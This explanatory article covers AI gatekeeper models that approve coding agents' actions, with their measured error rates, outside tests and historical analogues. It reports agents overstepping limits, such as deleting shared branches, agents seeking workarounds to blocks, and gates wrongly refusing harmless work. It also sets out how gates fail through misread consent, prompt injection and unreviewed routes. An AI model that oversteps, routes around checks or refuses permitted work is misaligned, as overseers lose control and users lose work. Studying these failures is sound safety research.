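# AI models that must approve other models' outputs, and how such gatekeepers fail

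## What a gatekeeper model is

A gatekeeper model is an AI model that must approve another AI model's output before that output takes effect. The output might be a command, a payment, an email or a change to a program. Institutions have required similar approval for centuries. Church censors and government licensers had to approve books before printers could lawfully sell them, and medical boards still decide who may practise. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made a gatekeeper model the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's behalf). Until then, Claude Code asked the user for approval by default, and users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

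Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist only on the user's machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, another model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, nobody could undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of real incidents. In one of those incidents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a server.

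A reviewing model is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions. First, it reviews the command before the command takes effect, while the branches still exist. Second, its refusal is binding, so a command it blocks does not run, even if the coding agent (the overseen model) would otherwise run it. Third, its approval is sufficient, so a command it allows runs without review by anyone else. A model that meets all three conditions is a single approver, and no other reviewer can catch its mistaken approvals before the command runs.

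A gatekeeper model's refusal stops an action only if the surrounding software enforces it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) writes that a gate "that cannot change execution records assent and nothing more." Jarmak's own approval queue was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person had decided on them. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so the queue could report that approval existed while actions bypassed it.

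### Monitors, judges, advisers and people

A monitor raises an alarm but doesn't stop what it is watching. Claude Code uses the same classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "block" and "allow") as both a gate and a monitor. When the agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the classifier acts as a gate, checking the handover and denying it if necessary. When the subagent finishes, the classifier acts as a monitor and reads the record of what the subagent did. If something looks wrong, the software puts a warning in front of the results but still passes them on.

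Monitors matter because a gatekeeper reviews only the actions sent to it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main agent works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer where it may act freely, and a reviewing model approves or denies requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. Those actions ran on a standing permission, a rule set in advance that lets a class of actions go without review. A model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or could send the reviewer a request that looked innocent. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the agent's reasoning monitored as well.

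Developers use judge models to score answers during training or to rank systems on a benchmark. A low score doesn't block an output by itself, but a judge becomes a gatekeeper as soon as software holds back everything that scores below a threshold. One of Jarmak's systems, for example, compares a quality score from repeated model review with a threshold of 850 out of 1,000. Jarmak points out that a threshold can block work reliably even if the score doesn't track what people care about.

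An adviser can object to an action but cannot block it. Many code-review tools are advisers, because the programmer can merge a change regardless of the model's comments. An adviser and a gate can look identical from the outside, since both produce a record marked "rejected". Jarmak tells them apart by deliberately breaking things in a contained environment. The tester rejects an action, lets a request time out, removes a program the gate depends on, tries another route to the same command, and checks what runs. If the rejected action goes through on any path, the reviewer was an adviser.

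A human approver is the closest equivalent to a gatekeeper model, because a person clicking "allow" or "deny" can meet all three conditions. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval and only the approver changes. But a user who asked for old branches to be deleted knows which branches they meant, while a model has to work it out from the conversation. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognised a dangerous action and then wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the shared history.

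### Two errors and the threshold between them

A gatekeeper makes a false approval when it lets through something it should have stopped, and a false refusal when it stops something it should have let through. In the laboratories' papers, these are false negatives and false positives, because the gate's task is to detect danger and a "negative" means it found none. Some papers instead report recall, the share of dangerous actions the gate catches, so 90 percent recall means a 10 percent false-approval rate.

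The false-approval rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gatekeeper approves, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless actions that it refuses. Neither can be calculated from the overall approval rate alone. Codex's reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, which could mean that it is very accurate and most requests are harmless, or that it approves nearly everything, dangerous or not.

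Now suppose the gate gives every action a danger score *s* and refuses whenever *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. Then:

- false-approval rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the action is dangerous)
- false-refusal rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the action is harmless)

Raising the threshold *t* stops fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a gate that is better at telling harmless actions from dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at understanding what the user wanted.

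Many gates have no explicit score, and wording does the work of the threshold. Claude Code's classifier runs in two stages. A fast filter, with an instruction to err towards blocking, looks at each action. Only what it flags gets a slower look, with written reasoning, and the gate refuses an action only if both looks go against it. The slower look can therefore release actions but never block new ones, so it has to push the error rates in opposite directions. Anthropic measured false refusals on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and false approvals on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped:

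| | False refusals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Fifty-two cases is a small sample, so the right-hand column is rough. The direction is clear enough.

Whether the slower look is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. The fast filter alone would wrongly refuse about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Both stages together would wrongly refuse about 40 and miss 1.7. Adding the slower look therefore prevents about 809 needless refusals but lets through about one more dangerous action, so it is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless refusals.

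In an account of its automated code reviewer, OpenAI argues that users bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, and says it knowingly accepted somewhat lower recall to make the reviewer more usable. This is a fair argument for tolerating some false approvals, since a strict gate catches nothing once users turn it off, but it doesn't establish how many to tolerate. Accepting false approvals to avoid needless refusals looks like a poor trade wherever the agent can reach a production database. A needless refusal in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because the agent gets the reason for the denial and looks for another way. Anthropic itself advises against using its gate in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

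### Hard cases

A reviewer can be a gatekeeper even if an administrator can switch it off, provided the model it oversees can't. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an organisation can remove the classifier with one setting, and sessions then start in a mode where a person approves actions. Users can also choose a mode that skips almost all checks. However, asking the agent in chat to change the mode has no effect, and the classifier is instructed by default to block attempts by the agent to edit its own permissions.

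The reviewer in Codex is a gatekeeper rather than an adviser, even though a user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry. The retry goes back through the reviewer, which treats the user's approval as evidence and can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code also has a class of refusals that no request can override. A user who wants such an action has to leave the mode that uses the gatekeeper or run the command by hand, and both bypass the gatekeeper.

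Some gates pass cases to a person, which is called escalation. A gate that escalates only doubtful cases is still the gatekeeper for the cases it decides itself, while the person is the approver for the rest. A gate that escalated everything would only be routing cases to the person. The two coding agents escalate after repeated refusals. Anthropic hands approval back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and OpenAI interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. This is a sensible way to restrain an agent that keeps attempting refused actions, but it does nothing about false approvals, because an action that the gate confidently and wrongly approves never reaches the person.

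When two gatekeeper models act in sequence, an action runs only if both approve it. Each is still a gatekeeper model, although its approval alone is not enough. Claude Code's two-stage classifier is instead one gate with a built-in appeal, since an action that passes the fast filter needs no further approval. A second gate that can veto reduces false approvals but adds false refusals, while an appeal does the reverse. Legal scholars neglected chains of gatekeepers for a long time. Tuch (2010) complained in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that the literature assumed one gatekeeper per transaction, when several interdependent ones are usually involved.

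A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. When a project publishes an AI's proofs if and only if the checker accepts them, all three conditions hold. But the checker is a gate, not a gatekeeper *model*, because it applies its rules mechanically and interprets nothing. Coding agents also have such gates. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, fixed rules that deny an action or require asking the user apply before the classifier runs. Fixed rules are predictable but narrow. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but it can't detect that someone wrote down the wrong theorem. Trębacz and colleagues describe a model-based gate as giving up predictability in order to judge cases that nobody could have written rules for.

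### The legal theory of gatekeepers

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, traces the term "gatekeeper" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 applied it to the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the family table. Lawyers later used it loosely for auditors, bankers and others who stand between a company and its investors. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, reports one definition that requires a position where a deal cannot close without the gatekeeper's approval, then adopts a broader one that includes advisers and after-the-fact monitors. A gatekeeper model fits the narrower definition. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, uses the term in a newer, separate sense for the auditors and public bodies that check AI systems, and adds that it does not imply an AI doing the checking.

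The theory comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should hold people liable for wrongs they did not commit but could have prevented. Kraakman's gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation that the wrongdoer needs. For example, a fraudulent company needs an auditor to sign its accounts, and the auditor can stall the fraud by refusing.

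When is it worth making someone a gatekeeper? Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers directly.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
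- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs that fall on innocent third parties, which for a gatekeeper model would include the false refusals.

Reliable prevention matters most, and it requires above all that the wrongdoer have no easy substitute for the gatekeeper. An auditor's refusal achieves little if the company can hire a more obliging auditor. The option to switch can also corrupt the remaining auditors because, as Langenbucher notes, an audit firm may find it rational to advertise how accommodating it is. An overseen model cannot choose among rival reviewers, but it may have other routes to the same result, such as a different command or an action the gate never examines. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, the agent receives an instruction from the software not to seek the same outcome by a workaround,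 but this instruction does not close the other routes.

The analogy is weaker on incentives. Liability works on auditors because they have money and a reputation to lose. A model has neither, so its honesty has to come from its training, its instructions and the company that runs it. In both Claude Code and Codex, that company also made the model that the gatekeeper oversees. Laby argues that gatekeepers who depend on their clients are unconsciously biased when judging them, and that independent gatekeepers do the job better. Laby's evidence concerns people, so it is only a reason to check whether models behave the same way.

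Kraakman's framework helps explain when a gate is worth having. Four failures recur in the older approval regimes. Capture is a lasting bias in the approver's decisions towards an interest other than the one it was set up to serve. A bottleneck is a gate that receives more work than it can review well in the time allowed. An ossified standard is an approval rule that stays in force after the knowledge or conditions behind it have changed. Routing around is getting a result without the approval that was meant to be required for it.

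## Gatekeepers in use and proposed

How much these failures affect AI gatekeepers depends on the gates' design and error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about the gates in their coding agents, and outsiders have tested those gates. Two research proposals would replace them with stricter ones, but neither has produced a working gate yet.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls Claude Code's gatekeeper "auto mode". On its launch day, 24 March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as an alternative to the setting that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic published an account of the design the next day and has since extended the August default to interactive sessions on every plan.

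Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, including any standing permissions. It then lets through actions that only read, such as searching a file, and most edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change so that a person can inspect and undo it. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

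The classifier is an ordinary language model with a long set of written instructions. In March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by default it now runs on Claude Sonnet 5. The March instructions contained more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and skipping reviews that protect other people's work. The classifier has to judge an action by its effect, not its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier must evaluate what the script does.

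The fast filter answers yes or no without giving reasons, so it uses little compute. If it flags an action, the slower stage gets the same material with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before a verdict. Because the two inputs are almost identical, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage. Anthropic therefore runs the reasoning stage only on the small share of actions that the filter flags.

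The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could include a persuasive argument for running a command, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's commands, since web pages and files can contain hostile instructions.

In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and results. When it received only the commands, it made the fewest false approvals but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made up the name.

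Since March, Anthropic has restored some context to the classifier's input, none of which depends on the agent's account of what it is doing. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

When Claude Code's classifier refuses an action, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. In March, repeated refusals ended a session if no user was present to take over. In the current version, the agent keeps working, but the refused action doesn't run. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict. The failure of Jarmak's approval queue shows why blocking is the right default.

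### Why most misses were about consent

In Anthropic's March tests, the two stages together approved 17 percent of the real cases of overreach and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The fast filter alone approved 1.8 percent of those attempts.

The 17 percent figure amounts to about nine missed cases. With so few, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found the cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. If that overreach is also harder for a classifier to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

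Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, which is harder to judge than danger. Danger is usually clear from the command itself, such as one that deletes a database. To judge consent, the classifier has to decide what the person's earlier statements allowed, and those may be vague. In the typical miss, it found something that resembled approval and didn't check whether the approval covered everything the action would affect. For example, it might have treated a user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

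The two-stage design probably makes this worse, because the slower stage exists to release flagged actions, and apparent consent is the most obvious reason to release one. Going by the miss rates with and without that stage, about six in ten final misses were actions the filter had flagged and the slower stage then released. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

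The current rules define consent more narrowly. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites the shared history of a project), while "force-push this branch" does. Naming the type of action is not enough, so "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block. An approval covers only one action, unless the user clearly extends it to future ones.

Prohibitions have a broader effect than approvals. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the ban by reading the conversation each time, so the ban is lost if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

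These rules address the right problem. How much they help is unclear, because the results Anthropic published in August do not include a repeat of the March test on real overreach.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. The agent must request approval before it runs a command with wider permissions, reaches a blocked network address, edits files outside its permitted folders or opens a new website. The request goes to a second Codex agent, which at launch ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues separate acting from approving because an agent under pressure to finish a task tends to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle.

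OpenAI's reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. With this context, it can check whether "abc123" appeared in a list of the user's jobs. But it is also exposed to the persuasive explanations and hostile text that Anthropic chose to keep from its classifier.

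In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, 720 actions reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests instead of three. That is in line with OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often.

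OpenAI estimated the reviewer's false-refusal rate by giving it real requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of them. If all the requests were harmless, the false-refusal rate is 0.9 percent. But users approve nearly everything, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure false approvals well, so OpenAI used partly synthetic cases:

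- The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach, which gives a false-approval rate of 9.7 percent.
- It refused 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) in three categories of attack. With deletion and tampering included, the figure fell to 90.2 percent. OpenAI explains that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.
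- On a set of hard monitoring cases, it caught 96.1 percent. This measure is more lenient, because refusing any action in a sequence counts as catching the whole sequence.

OpenAI's gate missed 9.7 percent of synthetic cases, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of real overreach. These rates do not show that OpenAI's gate is safer, because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7 percent of synthetic leaks, so the choice of cases can change the result by a factor of three.

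Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and report that testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. The published rates therefore apply to agents that make mistakes or are tricked by someone else's instructions, not to agents that are trying to get past the reviewer.

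### An independent test with an 81 percent miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many items it could match, and whether the stakes were low or high.

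For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster held similar jobs that the agent had to leave alone. The agents worked in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list of permitted items. A human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

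| | Dangerous, approved | Dangerous, blocked | Harmless, approved | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| Project file edits, never reviewed | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0 percent), partly because it doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of all 253 actions (36.8 percent). But the classifier also often erred on the actions it reviewed, approving 64 of 91 dangerous ones (70.3 percent) and blocking 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9 percent).

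The two studies drew their dangerous actions from very different places, so the nearly fivefold gap between their miss rates does not show that Anthropic understated its own. Ji and colleagues themselves reject that reading. Anthropic collected cases from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues built situations in which permitted and forbidden items sat side by side and looked alike. They also counted any action on a forbidden item as dangerous, even when the stakes were low, whereas someone had thought each of Anthropic's cases worth refusing or flagging.

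The ambiguous tasks also test the design where it is weakest. A reviewer often needs to know what is on the cluster and who owns it to tell which of two similar jobs the user meant. That information is in the results of the agent's commands, which Anthropic withholds from the classifier. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier instead reacts to commands that affect many things at once. Its miss rate was 94.4 percent when the request named one item and 77.6 percent when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the four kinds of task explain part of that gap.

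Higher stakes made the classifier stricter without making it much more accurate. When the task involved production systems or other shared resources, false approvals fell from 88.1 to 74.7 percent, but false refusals rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. Overall, the gate raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7 to 32.8 percent. Almost all the benefit came from service-restart tasks, where the share rose from 43.8 to 59.4 percent.

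The study is limited to one agent model in artificial environments, with one run per request, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Even so, it gives good reason not to assume that auto mode's miss rate is always 17 percent. The rate may be lower for a team that mostly edits code in its own repository, and is likely to be much higher for one that gives agents vague instructions to tidy up shared servers.

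### Later tests

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

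The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, since Anthropic could have patched against the attacks it knew about without improving anything else. Anthropic cautions that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real work, because Apollo chose its attacks to find weak points.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both coding agents against prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

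An attack has to get past both the agent and the gate, so these results don't rank the two gates. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time, which left almost nothing for Claude Code's gate to catch. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03 percent of the time, and Codex's sandbox and reviewer together prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence that Codex's protections work than that Claude Code's gate does. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

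In a further test, which Anthropic ran alongside 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of planted dangerous commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he notes that 11 percent still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. His request is reasonable, because Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these later tests and the one fully independent study had the worst results.

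### Gates on text

A gatekeeper model can also review what a chatbot writes, which takes effect when a person reads it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from a written list of rules, or "constitution". Under these rules, the chatbot should help with college chemistry but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

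According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that Anthropic's researchers developed because the added expense and refusals made the original hard to deploy.

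The replacement has two stages, like auto mode. A probe screens every exchange by reading the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it writes. This takes very little extra compute because the model computes them anyway. UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges. A larger classifier then reads the question and the answer, and the system combines its score with the probe's.

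In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. It increases computation by about 1 percent. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability, which Anthropic expresses as 0.005 per thousand queries. This is the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, not the false-approval rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system lets through.

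The text gate's false-refusal rate is an eighth of auto mode's 0.4 percent. One likely reason is that the text gate's task is easier. It has to recognise a dangerous subject but can ignore consent, because a user's agreement doesn't make help with a nerve agent acceptable. Auto mode has to consider what the user wanted, because that affects whether an action such as deleting a branch is acceptable.

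### Gates that would demand a proof

All of these gates rely on a model's judgement. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals that would require a mathematical guarantee instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it by three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings respond to what it does.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
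- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model can predict.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the second case, a gate would approve a system only if the verifier could show that

P(the system violates *S*, according to *M*) ≤ ε

where *M* is the world model, *S* the specification and ε the largest risk that people are willing to accept.

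Suppose an AI designs a controller for an electricity grid. The world model describes how demand varies and how the generators respond, and the specification requires the grid's frequency to stay within set limits. The verifier must show that the chance of leaving those limits in a given year is below, say, one in a million. If it can't, the gate refuses the controller, even if the controller is safe.

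A gate of this kind wrongly refuses a safe system whenever the system is too complicated to verify. If the verifier is sound, the gate approves a system that exceeds the accepted risk only when the world model or the specification is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore says the world model should err on the side of caution where feasible and include every future effect that bears on the specification, though it doesn't have to describe the whole world.

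This standard would be hard to meet for a request to clean up old branches, because the difficulty is in knowing which branches the user meant. Someone would have to write that down before a verifier could check anything. The approach looks more promising for electricity grids and aircraft, where engineers already agree on much of what counts as safe.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put the idea into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, success would depend on showing that the programme's "gatekeeper AI" worked in a safety-critical domain. ARIA looked for organisations that would use it to build products for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme's larger, political aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers whose guarantees others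 could verify.

The programme has since changed course. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop the specialised AI that the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explained that AI models had improved faster than expected, and that he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the specialised AI's abilities anyway.

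In May 2026 Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, confirmed in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from training such systems to building verification tools. Ammann added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's total budget at £59 million. The programme now centres on an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, and £22 million of its budget supports eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

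This does not refute the mathematics, which ARIA is still funding, but the assumption that the gate would be hard to avoid was weaker. ARIA acknowledges that events falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention applies here too, since a gate that requires proofs restrains only developers who must submit to it.

Ammann expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, while a small trusted program checks them. As this work grows, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit carefully even with better tools.

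### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another kind of gatekeeper, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would make predictions and explain them without pursuing goals, and one use would be to guard against AI agents that do pursue goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that checks only whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm, and rejects the action if it is.

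The gate can fail when the predictor is unsure how the world works. Suppose the predictor gives 95 percent probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and 5 percent to a theory on which the chance is 40 percent. The weighted average is about 2 percent, so a gate with a 5 percent limit would approve the action. But if the less likely theory is true, the gate has approved an action with a 40 percent chance of causing harm.

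A 2025 conference paper listed by Mila, the Montreal AI institute, addresses this problem by looking for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In simplified form, the method multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as its upper estimate of harm. In the example, the products are 0.00095 and 0.02, so the gate uses the 40 percent estimate and refuses. The method protects against false approvals but causes more false refusals. The paper ends with open problems that researchers would have to solve before the method could become a practical guardrail.

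Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a formal argument for the system's safety, published that July. Training would teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would also never reward the system for the consequences of its predictions, so it would have no incentive to distort an answer to influence events. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous system is extremely small.

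Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice, and argue that it may arrive too late because the leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Both objections came up in an interview with Bengio that Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

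The safety argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero states that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The argument therefore leaves out most known failures of current gates. When auto mode approved actions it should have stopped, it had usually misread what the user had agreed to, and a predictor without hidden goals could make the same mistake.

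## Older approval regimes and what they can show

Gatekeeper models came into wide use only in 2026, so nobody knows how well they will work over decades. Churches, governments and professions have been approving other people's work for far longer. The Catholic Church and the English government approved books one at a time, while licensing boards approve a person once and then let them work.

### The imprimatur

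An imprimatur (Latin for "let it be printed") is permission from a bishop or other official to print a particular book. Before giving it, the bishop has a censor read the text. A censor who finds nothing objectionable issues a *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"). The Holy See's *Code of Canon Law* contains the current rules, and *On Some Aspects of the Use of the Instruments of Social Communication* (Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, 1992) explains how bishops should apply them.

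Suppose a theologian writes a religion textbook for Catholic schools. The procedure has five steps:

1. The theologian submits the text to the bishop of their own diocese or of the place of publication.
2. The bishop passes it to one or more censors, who must set aside favouritism and judge it only against the Church's teaching on faith and morals.
3. The censor gives a written opinion.
4. If the opinion is favourable, the bishop decides whether to give permission.
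5. If the bishop agrees, the publisher prints his name in the book, with the date and place of the permission. If he refuses, he must tell the author why.

The textbook therefore needs approval from both the censor and the bishop. Their approval means that they found nothing in it contrary to Church teaching, not that they agree with the author's opinions. An AI gate's approval is just as narrow. When Claude Code's classifier allows a command, it has found no reason to block it, but the command may still be a poor way to do the job.

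An imprimatur covers only the text that the censor read. A new edition or a translation needs further permission, but a plain reprint does not. A bishop can withdraw an imprimatur if the book turns out to contain errors. On three occasions in the 1980s, the Holy See ordered bishops to do this after complaints about religion textbooks.

An author who asks for permission has a right to an answer and can appeal a refusal to Rome. The author can also apply to the other eligible bishop, so the first bishop isn't strictly a single approver. But the author must disclose the first refusal, and the second bishop can't give permission until he has learned the first bishop's reasons. This is a good rule because it allows a second opinion without letting authors quietly shop for a lenient approver.

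The Code requires approval for catechisms, prayer books and school textbooks on religion. For most other books on religion it only recommends approval, although a bishop can demand to see a particular work, and churches may not sell religious books that lack permission. The safeguards for authors are fairly recent. *Censorship of Books (Canon Law)* describes a dramatic change after the Second Vatican Council, beginning with a decree of 1975. In 1907, Pope Pius X had tightened censorship to halt the spread of Modernism, a movement to reconcile Catholic teaching with modern scholarship. The current procedure is therefore a poor guide to how censors treated authors in earlier centuries.

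### The haskama

The Jewish counterpart of the imprimatur is the haskama, a letter in which a rabbi approves a religious book. The rabbi writes in his own name rather than on behalf of a hierarchy, so there are many possible approvers.

Some communities made approval compulsory. Under the Synod of the Italian Jewish Communities' *Takkanot (Regulations)*, issued at Ferrara in 1554, printers needed permission from three ordained rabbis and the consent of local community leaders to print a new book, and had to print the approvers' names at the front. The number of signatories varied elsewhere. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, Jews who bought an unapproved book risked a fine of 25 gold scudi, which went to the poor. Over time, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, the purposes of letters of approval included recommending a book, protecting the author's rights and keeping out passages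 that might provoke the Church's censors.

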